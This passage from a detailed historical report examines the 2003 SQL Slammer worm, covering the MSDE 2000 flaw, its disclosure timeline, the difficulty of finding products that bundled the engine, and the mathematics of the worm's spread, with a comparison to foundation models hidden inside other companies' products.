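# SQL Slammer and the database engine hidden inside other companies' products, with its parallel in embedded AI models

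## The worm of January 2003 and the database engine it attacked

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human action. It began to spread across the internet shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked a flaw in two Microsoft products, SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 (Microsoft SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine). SQL Server 2000 was a database program that organisations bought and ran knowingly. MSDE 2000 was a free, cut-down version that other software companies could build into their own products. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw 185 days earlier, but many machines still lacked it, and some of the people who maintained those machines did not know that a Microsoft database was running on them.

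### SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000

A database engine is a program that stores data and answers requests for it, usually from another program. When a clerk looks up an order in an ordering program, that program sends the request to the database engine, which finds the record and returns it. Database engines normally run as servers, which are programs that wait for requests from other programs, on the same machine or across a network, and answer them. The machine a server runs on is also called a server.

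SQL Server 2000 was Microsoft's full product. An administrator installed it, maintained it and had reason to read Microsoft's notices about it. MSDE 2000 was a limited version of the same engine. According to Microsoft's *Upgrading the Redistributable Desktop Engine to SQL Server*, an MSDE database could hold at most two gigabytes, but most applications would run unchanged on either version. This appealed to developers, who could start with MSDE and move to SQL Server later. Any flaw in the code the two versions shared affected both.

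Microsoft's *How to obtain and install SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine (MSDE 2000)* described the engine as royalty-free and redistributable, so another firm could ship it to customers without paying for each copy. Those customers would hardly notice it, because MSDE 2000 had no user interface of its own and ran mostly in the background, as *Choosing and Using MSDE 2000 as the Database Engine for Your Application* (Kirby, 2002) told developers. People used it only through the application around it. In this report, a bundled engine is a copy that arrived inside another product, the bundling vendor is the company that shipped it, and the owner is the organisation that ran the finished product and bore the damage when it failed.

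### The flaw behind port 1434

A port is the number on an incoming message that identifies which program on a machine should receive it. Microsoft's database engine ordinarily took requests on port 1433. The 2000 version let an organisation run several copies of the engine on one machine, and since the copies could not all use one port, each additional copy had its own. Other programs needed a way to find that port, so Microsoft added a small directory, the SQL Server Resolution Service, which listened on port 1434 and replied with the right number. Microsoft (2002) described the arrangement in its security bulletin MS02-039 and added that earlier versions of SQL Server did not have the service and therefore did not have the flaw.

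*Slammer* (Panko, 2003) explains that an ordinary query to this directory contained a single byte of data. Microsoft's programmers had set aside a fixed amount of memory, a buffer, for handling queries, but the code never checked that the incoming data would fit. A message that was too long caused a buffer overflow, overwriting the memory next to the buffer, including the record of where the program should continue after handling the query. Random excess data crashed the engine, but an attacker who chose the data carefully could make the engine run instructions contained in the message.

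The directory also accepted messages from anyone, without a password, and it used UDP, a way of sending data without first setting up a connection. One message was therefore enough to take over a machine, and for that reason Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, considered the flaw particularly well suited to a fast worm.

Every bundled copy of MSDE 2000 had the flaw, but a message from outside could reach only some of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded US centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects and publishes reports of security flaws, noted in *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) that some applications containing the engine did not listen to the network by default.

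A patch repairs one or a few flaws, while a service pack is a large collection of repairs that a software maker issues together. The patch for this flaw made a conceptually simple change, limiting the size of the input that the Resolution Service accepted.

### From discovery to outbreak

David Litchfield, a co-founder of the British security firm NGSSoftware, found the flaw in May 2002. A bank in Frankfurt had hired the firm to try to break into its database servers, which the bank's staff had secured well enough that known methods would not work. Litchfield recalled in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010) that he noticed a small tool for finding SQL Servers sent a one-byte message to port 1434. He tried other messages on his own server, and it crashed almost at once. He traced the crash to a group of related flaws, sent Microsoft a write-up with working demonstration code, and then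 used the code to take over the bank's servers.

Microsoft knew of the flaw by the end of May 2002, but the exact day it was told is uncertain. Litchfield (2002) wrote in *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 Unauthenticated System Compromise*, an advisory published on 25 July, that his firm had alerted Microsoft on 17 May. His later account starts the story on 22 May, but 17 May is probably the better date because he recorded it within ten weeks. CERT/CC's *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 contains stack buffer overflow* (2002) lists 31 May as the date Microsoft was notified. This may not contradict Litchfield's account, because the notification dates listed for other companies are in early 2003, when the worm was already out, and so seem to be the days on which CERT/CC itself contacted each firm.

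Two of the early analyses put these events in July, and both seem mistaken. Moore and colleagues wrote that Litchfield discovered the weakness that month. Panko wrote that Mark Litchfield, David's brother, reported it on 17 July, a week before the patch came out. The error matters somewhat because it makes Microsoft's repair appear to have taken seven days, when it took between 54 and 68.

Microsoft posted MS02-039, the bulletin on the flaw that Slammer used, on 24 July 2002. The signed e-mail notice from Microsoft (2002) has the same date, and CERT/CC lists it as the day the flaw became public. In an August 2003 notice to plant operators about the worm, however, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) dated the patch to 10 July 2002. Microsoft did publish a patch for SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 on that day, but its bulletin, MS02-034 (Microsoft, 2002), dealt with three other flaws,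 in password encryption, in the bulk loading of data and in the permissions on a stored setting. An attacker could use those flaws only after gaining the ability to run commands on the database. (Microsoft thanked Mark Litchfield for reporting one of the three, which may be how his name got into Panko's account.) An owner who installed only the 10 July patch was still open to the worm.

Microsoft's first announcement, an e-mail of 24 July, listed only SQL Server 2000 as affected and omitted MSDE 2000. Microsoft added MSDE 2000 to the bulletin a day later, but still rated the danger to client systems, meaning ordinary desktop computers, as "None". For the flaws of 10 July, which were harder to exploit, it had rated client systems "Moderate" in a table that expressly covered MSDE. In January, CERT/CC also listed only SQL Server 2000 in the advisory it issued on the day of the outbreak. It added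 MSDE 2000 two days later, long after the worm had reached nearly every machine it could infect. Both times, administrators who knew they ran SQL Server were warned at once, but the people who most needed to be told that they might have the engine had to wait for a correction and notice it.

Litchfield had asked Microsoft whether he could discuss the flaws at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Microsoft agreed because the patch would be ready by then. He demonstrated his code there and warned that the next big worm could exploit the flaws if people did not install the patch. Litchfield says whoever wrote Slammer used that code as a template. Nobody caught the author. Litchfield later found two programming styles in the worm's code and suspects that more than one person wrote it, though he calls this a theory.

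He also writes that the outbreak made him think hard about what he would publish in future. His demonstration surely saved the worm's author some work, but it is difficult to judge how much it mattered. He describes the central flaw as trivial to exploit, and a skilled reader can get a good idea from a patch of what was wrong in the unpatched program, so somebody else could have written the code by studying Microsoft's patch.

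Owners had further chances to close the hole before the worm struck. Microsoft (2002) issued a cumulative patch, MS02-061, on 16 October, which included the July repair. Service Pack 3, released on 17 January 2003, eight days before the worm, also included it.

The worm was 376 bytes of code in a single message. It had no destructive payload and only made infected machines send copies of it to random addresses as fast as their connections allowed. This traffic flooded networks and took database servers out of service. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, and disrupted cash machines, an emergency call centre and a nuclear power plant. Microsoft had offered some reassurance in its July bulletin by pointing out that the engine ran by default with limited rights over the rest of the machine, but Moore and colleagues note that sending ordinary UDP messages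 takes no special rights. The NRC observed that shutting down a server was enough to remove Slammer, which lived only in memory. The flaw remained, however, and a server restarted without the patch could be infected again by the next copy to arrive. Litchfield reported in 2010 that Slammer was still circulating.

### A flaw in a component the owner does not know about

When a vendor publishes a patch, owners of the program learn that they need to repair it, and attackers learn that it has a flaw they can exploit. Owners usually benefit overall, provided that they recognise the program's name in the announcement. Those who do not know they have the program will not know to install the patch, but they still face the added risk of attack.

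In March 2003 Kaseya told CERT/CC that its Virtual System Administrator, a tool for managing an organisation's computers, came bundled with MSDE, and that customers whose networks left the relevant ports open were vulnerable. A customer could have checked every purchase record for Microsoft database software, found none, and reasonably concluded that MS02-039 did not apply to it. Panko thought that even organisations that looked for MSDE 2000 would probably miss the copies inside other software packages.

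Slammer is therefore evidence about two different failures that are easily confused. Many administrators knew that they had SQL Server 2000 and had access to a patch that Microsoft rated critical, but left it uninstalled for six months. Panko had considerable sympathy for them because the patches were awkward, but still called this professionally unacceptable. Reading bulletins diligently does not help people who don't know that a product they use contains the engine, because they have no reason to think that a bulletin applies to them. The central question in this case is what happens when a flaw sits in a component that the owner does not know is there. How much Slammer helps answer this depends on how many of its victims did not know they had the engine.

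The same question has come up again with artificial intelligence. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains for general use and that other companies build many products on. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and products connect to it over the network. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can copy, alter and run it. With either kind, a company can sell a product under its own name while a model from elsewhere provides much of what the product does, and the buyer may have no way to tell which model that is.

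Most writers who draw the comparison start with how few underlying models there are. In 2003, Geer and colleagues argued that a network of machines running identical software can fall to a single attack. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies that argument to foundation models with overlapping training data and similar designs. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models and found that 98,436, or 90.1%, descended from 161 base models. For hosted models, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold 80% of the market, and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its service. The same paper gives reasons to expect less damage than this suggests: each provider runs several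 families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider ready.

These arguments are about sharing, but MSDE 2000 was a problem partly because it was hidden. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) comes closer to this problem when it observes that firms building on the same few models acquire a common dependency that none of them can see from its own position. But such a firm may know which model it uses and be unable to see only how many others use it, while the owner of a bundled engine could not see its own dependency. The cases also differ in where the software runs. MSDE 2000 ran on the owner's machine, where a determined enough search could find it and a patch could repair it. An open-weight model inside a product may also run there. A hosted model runs on someone else's machine, so the owner cannot search for it or patch it, and the provider can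 change it for all its users without asking them.

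## How Microsoft's database engine came to be inside other companies' products

MSDE 2000 reached so many machines because Microsoft let companies that wrote business software include it in their products for free. A payroll or backup program has to store its records somewhere, but a reliable database engine takes a lot of work to build, and few vendors wanted to write their own.

### Why vendors chose it

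Developers who worked with Microsoft's tools in the 1990s had two engines to choose from. Microsoft Jet came with the Access database program, and each user's copy of an application worked directly on a shared file. SQL Server ran as a true server but was expensive to include in a product. According to Database Journal's *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine MSDE*, developers often chose by price, then changed their designs to fit the cheaper engine.

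Microsoft removed the need for this compromise in May 1999, when Paul Maritz, one of its vice presidents, announced the Microsoft Data Engine (MSDE) 1.0 at a conference in Dallas. It reproduced the core functions of SQL Server 7.0. According to *msde sql data for the desktop* (1999), anyone with a licence for Visual Studio 6.0 or Office 2000 Developer, two packages of programming tools, could redistribute it free of charge. A vendor therefore had to pay only for its programmers' tools. The terms for MSDE 2000 were similar. *SQL Slammer and Other UDP Port 1434 Threats* (Ray, 2003) names Visual Studio .NET and Office XP Developer as tools that came with the right to redistribute it.

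Because MSDE shared code with SQL Server, a vendor could write one product and sell it both to small offices, with MSDE included, and to large firms that already ran SQL Server. Microsoft presumably hoped that many small customers would outgrow the free engine and pay for SQL Server.

The lack of a user interface also suited vendors, because their customers did not have to learn to run a database. Kirby notes that the only tool in the package was OSQL, a utility that accepted typed commands.

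Kirby's guide came out in October 2002, about three months after Microsoft disclosed the flaw that Slammer later used. In it, Kirby advised developers and administrators to secure their databases and visit Microsoft's security site regularly, but did not mention the flaw. Even a careful developer who followed the guide could have kept shipping the vulnerable version.

### What happened during an installation

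Vendors had to put the engine into their own installers, and Microsoft offered two ways to do this. A vendor's installer could start MSDE's own setup program, or the vendor could add merge modules, ready-made pieces of an installation package, to its own package. Microsoft supplied MSDE 2000 as 25 merge modules and explained that using them joined the application and the engine into one product "under a single product code". With merge modules, Windows therefore recorded one installed product, although it contained two companies' software.

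Neither way took much skill. InstallShield, a tool for building software installers, had a wizard that added MSDE 2000 to a package after the developer picked a few options. Revenera's *InstallShield 2012 Spring Express Edition* still describes that wizard, nine years after Slammer.

Next, the customer ran the product's installer, which put both the application and the engine on the machine. The vendor could use a settings file to choose the engine's location and name in advance. The engine then ran as a Windows service, a program that runs in the background without anyone opening it, and the user saw only the application.

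The engine usually also listened on the network, though CERT/CC had noted that some applications containing it did not do so by default. Ray's claim that MSDE 2000 always listened on UDP port 1434, however the vendor had set up its other connections, is therefore probably too strong. But a vendor had to take some care to ship the engine with that port closed, and many applications gained nothing from the open port because they used the engine only from the same machine.

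The Automated Security Self-Evaluation Tool (ASSET) is a well-documented example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it away to help organisations complete a questionnaire about the security of their own computer systems. The *Automated Security Self-Evaluation Tool User Manual* (Swanson, Fabius and colleagues, 2003) describes an installer that set up ASSET together with the components it required, including MSDE. The user then had to set a database password, update the engine with a service pack and disable its network communications, among other tasks. ASSET, the Java software it used and MSDE each had to be uninstalled separately, so a user who removed only ASSET would still have had the database engine installed, with no application that needed it.

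A single machine could also hold several named copies of MSDE 2000, according to *Visio Enterprise Network Tools installed with MSDE 2000*, a Microsoft support article about one of the company's own affected products. Patching one product's copy did not necessarily repair the others.

### MSDE 1.0 and MSDE 2000

Slammer could infect MSDE 2000 but not MSDE 1.0. *Microsoft Puts Out 5 Security Bulletins Overnight* (2002) noted that in the older engine's day, a machine could run only one copy of the database. MSDE 1.0 therefore lacked the Resolution Service and its faulty code.

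MSDE 1.0 still had another weakness. Like SQL Server 2000, it came with an administrator account whose password was blank unless someone set one, according to an entry in GCVE's *Microsoft sql_server_desktop_engine 2000*, a catalogue of known flaws. The entry lists other companies' products that had the problem because they contained the engine, including Compaq's Insight Manager, and records that worms had exploited the blank password.

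At least one security specialist had seen the wider danger before Slammer. In *TCP/1433 MS-SQL*, Liston (2002) wrote about Spida, a worm that attacked Microsoft's databases that year, and warned that an organisation without SQL Server might have another product that left it just as exposed. He named management tools from Dell, Compaq and IBM that contained the SQL Server 7 engine, and said some of Cisco's telephone products also contained Microsoft's database. But someone who owned a Dell management tool had little reason to read a specialist paper on network ports.

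### How far the engine had spread

When the worm struck, nobody had a complete list of products that contained MSDE 2000. Microsoft published a list, and CERT/CC directed readers to it, but it covered only Microsoft's own products. Four days after the outbreak, an administrator pointed out this gap on the security mailing list Bugtraq (Laudat, 2003). His company used Websense Reporter and McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator, which usually installed MSDE by default, and he hoped Microsoft or someone else would compile a broader list.

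Chip Andrews, an independent security consultant, was already listing products that contained the engine on his website, sqlsecurity.com. His list had more than 30 products by the Wednesday after the outbreak, according to Neowin's *Slammer may not feed on Microsoft alone*. Andrews thought most of them probably posed a reduced danger. A copy in GRC's *SQL Sapphire / SQL-Hell Slammer Worm News* (2003) has 43 names, including the computer game Age of Mythology. By 28 February, when Ray copied the list into an appendix, it had grown to 197 entries. Much of this growth must have come from people finding the engine in products that had contained it all along.

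The entries came from very different trades:

| Kind of product | Entry on the list | Engine version given |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Veritas Backup Exec 9.0 | SQL 2000/MSDE 2000 |
| Office telephone system | Artisoft TeleVantage 4 | SQL 7/MSDE 1.0 |
| Building access | Casi Rusco Secure Perfect | SQL 2000/MSDE 2000 |
| Payroll | Paychex Payroll PC | SQL 2000/MSDE 2000 |
| Laboratory instruments | Affymetrix Microarray | SQL 7/MSDE 1.0 |
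| Laboratory instruments | Beckman Biomek FX | Unknown |
| Industrial control | Wonderware InTouch, 7.11 and above | SQL 2000/MSDE 2000 |
| Fire departments | Firehouse Software | SQL 2000/MSDE 2000 |
| Banking | Komercni Banka ProfiBanka | SQL 2000/MSDE 2000 |

The people who looked after most of these products, such as a building's door locks or a laboratory's robots, were not database administrators.

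In a second estimate, reported in *Patch and Pray* (Berinato, 2003), Russ Cooper of the security firm TruSecure counted about 130 third-party applications with MSDE. He also found the engine at half of TruSecure's clients. The sqlsecurity.com list has 197 entries, 31 for Microsoft's own products and 166 for other companies' products. Leaving out the 28 third-party entries labelled MSDE 1.0 gives 138, which is close to Cooper's count but may not be independent confirmation, because he may have used the same list. His finding about clients is more useful because it concerns organisations, though firms that paid TruSecure for security advice may not have been typical.

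Security products were also on the list. They included SecureScan NX, a network vulnerability scanner; StormWatch, which was meant to block attacks; and Patchlink's patch-management system, which helped administrators install patches like the one Slammer's victims lacked. Vigilante, the maker of SecureScan NX, told CERT/CC that its product shipped with MSDE and urged customers to update the engine. BindView, whose security tools required either MSDE or SQL Server, told CERT/CC that it had given its customers a tool for finding vulnerable machines about 24 hours after the flaw became public in July 2002. An attentive vendor that bundled the engine could evidently warn people in time, at least if it was a security company.

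NIST's ASSET was also listed, with its engine version given as "Unknown". CERT/CC recorded NIST's status as unknown in March as well. *Automated Security Self-Evaluation Tool Technical Documentation* (McLarnon, 2003), dated six days after the outbreak, includes a section on the "MSDE Network Vulnerability" and calls the engine the Microsoft SQL Server Desktop Engine. That was the name of the 2000 version, so ASSET probably contained the vulnerable generation. An agency that installed ASSET to assess the security of its systems could have installed the flaw with it.

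### Cisco's advisory of 26 January

Cisco, the network equipment company, had to do a lot of work to establish which of its own products were affected. It published an advisory the day after the outbreak (Cisco, 2003). The final version listed CallManager 3.3, which ran office telephone systems; Unity, which handled voicemail; and Building Broadband Service Manager 5.1, which managed internet access in places such as hotels. Companies bought CallManager as a telephone system, but it included a Microsoft database engine that Slammer could infect.

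Cisco revised the advisory five times in eight days. On 27 January it added text to cover MSDE 2000, which Microsoft and CERT/CC had also had to add to their first notices. Later that day it removed two products, Intelligent Contact Management and E-Mail Manager, because they were not vulnerable. On 3 February it removed version 5.0 of Building Broadband Service Manager. Cisco had built these products and still needed more than a week to get the list right, so customers had little hope of doing so from the outside.

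The repairs also differed by product, although the flaw in the database engine was the same. CallManager customers had to install a cumulative fix from Cisco, and Unity customers had separate upgrade instructions. Customers with Building Broadband Service Manager first had to install two earlier fixes, with a particular version of Java in between.

### Errors in the product list

The sqlsecurity.com list had a column for the version of the engine in each product. The 197 entries divide as follows:

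| Version given | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SQL 2000/MSDE 2000 | 96 | 49% |
| SQL 7/MSDE 1.0 | 30 | 15% |
| Unknown | 71 | 36% |

Read literally, the list includes 96 products that Slammer could infect, 30 that it could not, and others whose status is unclear, but none of these numbers is reliable.

The 96 include entries that did not involve a bundled engine, such as "MS SQL 2000", the full database product. The label also covers both products that came with MSDE 2000 and products that needed a SQL Server the customer already had. Directions on Microsoft's *Microsoft Applications that Use SQL Server Technology* (2004) distinguishes the two for Microsoft's own products. Application Center and Host Integration Server 2000 installed MSDE by default, while Microsoft's customer relationship software and most of its Great Plains accounting products required SQL Server. The sqlsecurity.com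 list gives all of these the same label, as it does Microsoft Office, although Kirby points out that Office XP came with MSDE 2000 on the disc but did not install it automatically.

Some of the "Unknown" entries were unnecessary, because vendors had already said whether the products were affected. All five Cisco entries are marked "Unknown", a month after Cisco had confirmed that three of the products were affected. Cisco had cleared the other two, Intelligent Contact Management and E-Mail Manager, on 27 January. The entry for Building Broadband Service Manager still covered version 5.0 as well as 5.1.

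Some products appear more than once, with different labels in the version column. Dell's IT Assistant has three entries under slightly different names, one for each of the column's labels. Microsoft's SharePoint Team Services has two, one for each generation of the engine. The vendors may have changed engines between releases. Liston had found the SQL Server 7 engine in version 6.0 of IT Assistant, and a different release may well have contained MSDE 2000. But the list gives no release number for any of the three Dell entries, so an owner could not tell which one applied.

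Other early lists had similar problems. Three days after the outbreak, *Slapper/Sapphire Vulnerable non-Microsoft products* (Wysopal, 2003) listed 12 products as containing the vulnerable engine and, as far as Wysopal knew, having no vendor bulletin. He posted a correction less than an hour later, because Veritas had warned Backup Exec customers on the day of the outbreak. The list also included Websense Reporter, but Williams (2003) replied to Laudat on Bugtraq that its latest version came with the older engine. Two more of the 12, McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator and Trend Micro's Damage Cleanup Server, later appeared on the sqlsecurity.com list with MSDE 1.0.

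A false alarm of this kind took up some of an administrator's time, but a false assurance could leave a machine open to the worm, and the list contained at least one. It labeled Kaseya's Virtual System Administrator "SQL 7/MSDE 1.0", but Kaseya told CERT/CC in March that the product included MSDE build 8.00.194. Build numbers that begin with 8 belong to the 2000 generation, and the machine that Ray used to demonstrate the Resolution Service reported the same build. Kaseya told customers to install Service Pack 3. A customer who had looked up the product on the list at the end of February would have had good reason to think that no repair was needed.

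A product correctly labeled as using MSDE 1.0 could still be vulnerable to Slammer in some installations. Netwiz, the maker of the telephone accounting system MonTel, told CERT/CC that a default installation contained only MSDE 1.0 and was not vulnerable. But a customer could also run MonTel on an existing copy of SQL Server 2000, which was vulnerable. Owners of such products therefore needed to know how they had been installed, which they could not learn from a list of product names.

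## How the worm spread, and how many of its victims ran the bundled engine

Network researchers measured Slammer's spread in some detail, but their data do not distinguish machines running MSDE 2000 from those running SQL Server 2000. The evidence for the claim that most victims ran MSDE 2000 is much weaker.

### The flaw and the worm's loop

The first byte of a message to the Resolution Service identified the kind of request. For one kind, Ray explains, the service treated the rest of the message as a name and looked up an entry under that name in the registry, where Windows programs keep their settings. To do this, it assembled a line of text in the buffer that included the name, and a name of several hundred bytes overflowed the buffer.

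The worm's code then ran with the same rights as the engine. In *An Exploit In Action*, a case study of one infected company, McReynolds (2003) wrote that MSDE ran as "Local System", an account that controls the whole machine, although Microsoft had offered reassurance that the engine's rights were limited. Slammer did not use that control, but a more harmful worm could have.

Once it was running, Slammer repaired the part of its code in memory that the overflow had damaged and opened a channel for sending UDP messages. It used the number of milliseconds the machine had been on as the starting point for a series of random numbers. It then repeatedly calculated the next number, treated it as an internet address, and sent a copy of itself to port 1434 at that address. It kept no record of the addresses it had tried.

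Each copy of the worm travelled as one packet, the unit in which networks carry data. The packet was 404 bytes, of which 376 were the worm and 28 were addressing. An infected machine sent each packet without waiting for a reply to the previous one.

Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, used TCP, in which two machines exchange opening messages before either sends any data. The worm therefore had to send an opening message to a random address and wait until an answer came or the attempt timed out. It ran many attempts side by side, but most were waiting at any given moment. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, who measured Slammer, puts Code Red's rate at about six addresses a second. The number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes, and according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC),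 the worm took about 12 hours to do most of its spreading. It infected 359,000 machines, far more than were counted for Slammer.

Slammer sent copies of itself as fast as each infected machine's network connection allowed. Weaver and colleagues calculated that a machine could send about 280 copies a second for each megabit per second of upload capacity, or 28,000 on a 100-megabit connection. Moore and colleagues observed rates of up to 26,000 a second, with an average of about 4,000 early in the outbreak.

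UDP made such a worm easy to write, but a TCP worm could be nearly as fast. It would have to send opening messages at full speed and handle the replies separately, which Moore and colleagues thought would be harder to write but feasible. They therefore warned against treating Slammer's speed as unique to this flaw.

### How researchers measured the spread

Moore and colleagues counted the worm's messages as they arrived at networks they could monitor, each with about 65,000 addresses, because nobody could observe the infections directly. Their best data came from an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged everything sent to it. Slammer chose addresses more or less at random, so a network with 1/65,536 of all internet addresses should have received about that share of the worm's messages. About 840 messages a second at such a network would mean 55 million a second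 across the internet.

That was roughly the peak, which the worm reached after about three minutes. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The team concluded that Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. The Wisconsin recording stopped after two minutes and 40 seconds, just before the peak, but the team got the same total from the other networks whose share of addresses it knew.

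The 90% figure is also an inference. The researchers could not tell when a particular machine became infected, because they detected an infected machine only when it happened to send something to a monitored address. They worked out how much of the internet the worm's messages must have covered by a given time, and from that the share of vulnerable machines it must have found.

In the first 30 minutes, observers recorded messages from 74,856 different addresses, 43% of them in the United States and 12% in South Korea. This count missed some infected machines because of mistakes in how the worm generated random numbers. The worm's author apparently meant to multiply the last number by 214,013, add 2,531,011, and keep the remainder after dividing by $2^{32}$, a standard formula that runs through every possible internet address before it repeats. But the author got a sign wrong and failed to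 clear an old value out of the processor, so that value got mixed into the number the worm added at each step.

As a result, the number added was always a multiple of four. Since 214,013 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by four, every number in a copy's series left the same remainder when divided by four. The same was true of the first number in each address the copy targeted. For example, a copy whose first target began with 12 could send only to addresses that began with a multiple of four. No copy could reach more than a quarter of the internet, and many were stuck in much shorter cycles.

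Many infected machines therefore never sent anything to the monitored networks and are missing from the count. The mistakes did little to slow the outbreak, because each copy took the starting value for its random numbers from its own machine's clock, and together the copies covered nearly all addresses. The estimate of the total message rate is therefore sound, but the count of 74,856 addresses is a minimum. Morrow passed on a report, on a mailing list for university security staff, that some vulnerable servers at the University of Auckland had escaped infection. The report's author blamed the worm's poor random numbers, but a filter or an overloaded link on the way to Auckland might explain it just as well.

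The count of infected machines depends on the worm's messages having carried real return addresses, and they probably did. Panko says Slammer used random false ones, but in the code that Ray takes apart, the worm opens an ordinary UDP channel, for which Windows supplies the machine's real address. If the return addresses had been random, monitors receiving hundreds of messages a second would also have logged far more than 75,000 different addresses in half an hour.

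Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking all traffic to UDP port 1434. Few essential services used the port, so blocking it caused little disruption. The blocks relieved congested networks but came too late to prevent infections. Weaver and colleagues estimated that a defence would have had to act within 30 seconds to a minute. In practice, a reachable machine escaped infection only if its owner had installed the patch or blocked the port before the outbreak.

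### Calculating the worm's speed

A short calculation gives nearly the same growth rate as the measurements and also shows how common a piece of software must be for this kind of worm to spread through it.

Suppose that $N$ machines on the internet have the flaw and that each infected machine sends $s$ messages a second to random addresses. There are $2^{32}$ possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a message has a chance of $N/2^{32}$ of reaching a vulnerable machine. Early on, when hardly any of those machines have the worm yet, each infected machine finds new victims at a rate of

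$$K = \frac{sN}{2^{32}}$$

per second. Take the measured average of 4,000 messages a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines. About one message in 57,000 finds a victim, an infected machine sends that many in 14 seconds, and $K$ is about 0.07. New victims start sending at once, so the total grows like compound interest. It doubles every $\ln 2/K$ seconds, or about 10 seconds.

Growth slows later because more and more messages reach machines that already have the worm. If $a$ is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, then $da/dt = Ka(1-a)$. Starting from one infected machine, the time needed to reach a share $a$ is

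$$t = \frac{1}{K}\left[\ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right]$$

For 90% this comes to 192 seconds, or 3.2 minutes.

The calculated doubling time of 10 seconds is close to the measured 8.5 seconds. Some of the difference may come from using 75,000 for $N$, which is only the minimum. About 88,000 vulnerable machines would give 8.5 seconds.

But the measured figure has its own problem. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, estimated that each infected machine initially found seven new victims a minute, and treated this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. A seventh of a minute is about 8.6 seconds, but that is how long one machine takes to find one victim. It leaves out the victims that newly infected machines find in the meantime. With compounding, seven a minute means doubling every 5.9 seconds, and the formula would then need about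 125,000 vulnerable machines. It is hard to tell which of the two figures the team got from its data and which it derived. Both are compatible with a count that was bound to miss machines.

The early press estimates fit less well. *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (Bekker, 2003) put the number of infected machines at about 35,000, while *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet* (Knight, 2003) reported an estimate of 250,000 from the antivirus company McAfee. At 4,000 messages a second from each machine, infections would have doubled every 21 seconds with 35,000 machines and every three seconds with 250,000. McAfee's number could still be right if it included machines inside company networks, which are not part of $N$ because messages from the internet could not reach them directly.

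The calculation gives 3.2 minutes to reach 90%, while the researchers reported "within ten minutes", mostly because the calculation assumes unlimited bandwidth. If 75,000 machines had each sent 4,000 messages a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The measured peak was 55 million, less than a fifth of that, because infected machines were competing for the same overloaded connections. Weaver and colleagues found that the simple growth curve fitted only about the first 40 seconds, and that some local connections were full in under a minute.

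With a ceiling of 55 million messages a second, the calculation gives about five minutes. The remaining difference is unsurprising, because some networks collapsed and temporarily kept the worm from reaching the machines behind them, and because ten minutes is an upper limit on a process that nobody could time exactly.

The same formula works for smaller populations. The table again assumes 4,000 messages a second and unlimited bandwidth:

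| Vulnerable machines | Messages needed to find one victim, early on | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | about 57,000 | 10 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 37,500 | about 115,000 | 20 seconds | 6.1 minutes |
| 20,000 | about 215,000 | 37 seconds | 10.8 minutes |

Before Slammer, security specialists generally thought that software on 20,000 machines or fewer was too rare for a worm that searched at random. That was reasonable for Code Red, which tried six addresses a second, because an infected machine would have needed about ten hours to find its first victim. At Slammer's speed, it would have needed less than a minute. Moore and colleagues concluded that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour, a more cautious estimate than the table gives, and that less popular software was now a workable target.

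This matters especially for bundled engines, because $N$ counts every reachable machine with the flaw, whichever product installed the engine. If a product with 500 customers contained MSDE 2000, its 500 copies belonged to the same population as all the others, and the worm could reach them with the same message. The vendor might reasonably have assumed that its product had too few customers for anyone to write a worm for it.

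However, the outbreak would probably have happened without the bundled copies. If half of the 75,000 machines ran MSDE 2000 and all of those had been safe, the worm would still have infected the other 37,500 in about six minutes, or sooner if the full SQL Servers had faster connections. The share of victims that ran MSDE 2000 is therefore very useful for understanding who suffered and who had to clean up, but it does not explain why the worm spread so fast.

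### Did most of the victims run MSDE 2000?

The claim that most infections came from copies of MSDE embedded in other products goes back at least to Robert Graham, then chief scientist at the security company Internet Security Systems. In a weblog post of 16 February, *SQL slammer analysed*, Willison (2003) wrote that Graham's analysis had confirmed it. According to the post, these copies were much less likely than SQL Server to be patched or protected by a firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted network traffic). Willison does not mention how Graham counted the infections.

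Ray made a similar claim in March, that the worm infected more client machines (ordinary desktops or laptops) running MSDE than machines running SQL Server. This is not independent support, because Ray thanks Graham in his acknowledgements and writes that Graham's paper and their discussions motivated him.

#### The argument from the product list

Ray's own reason is the length of the list of products that contained the engine. But to get from that list to a number of machines, we would need to know how many copies of each product customers had installed, how many of those installations included the engine, how many were running it without the patch, and how many the worm could reach.

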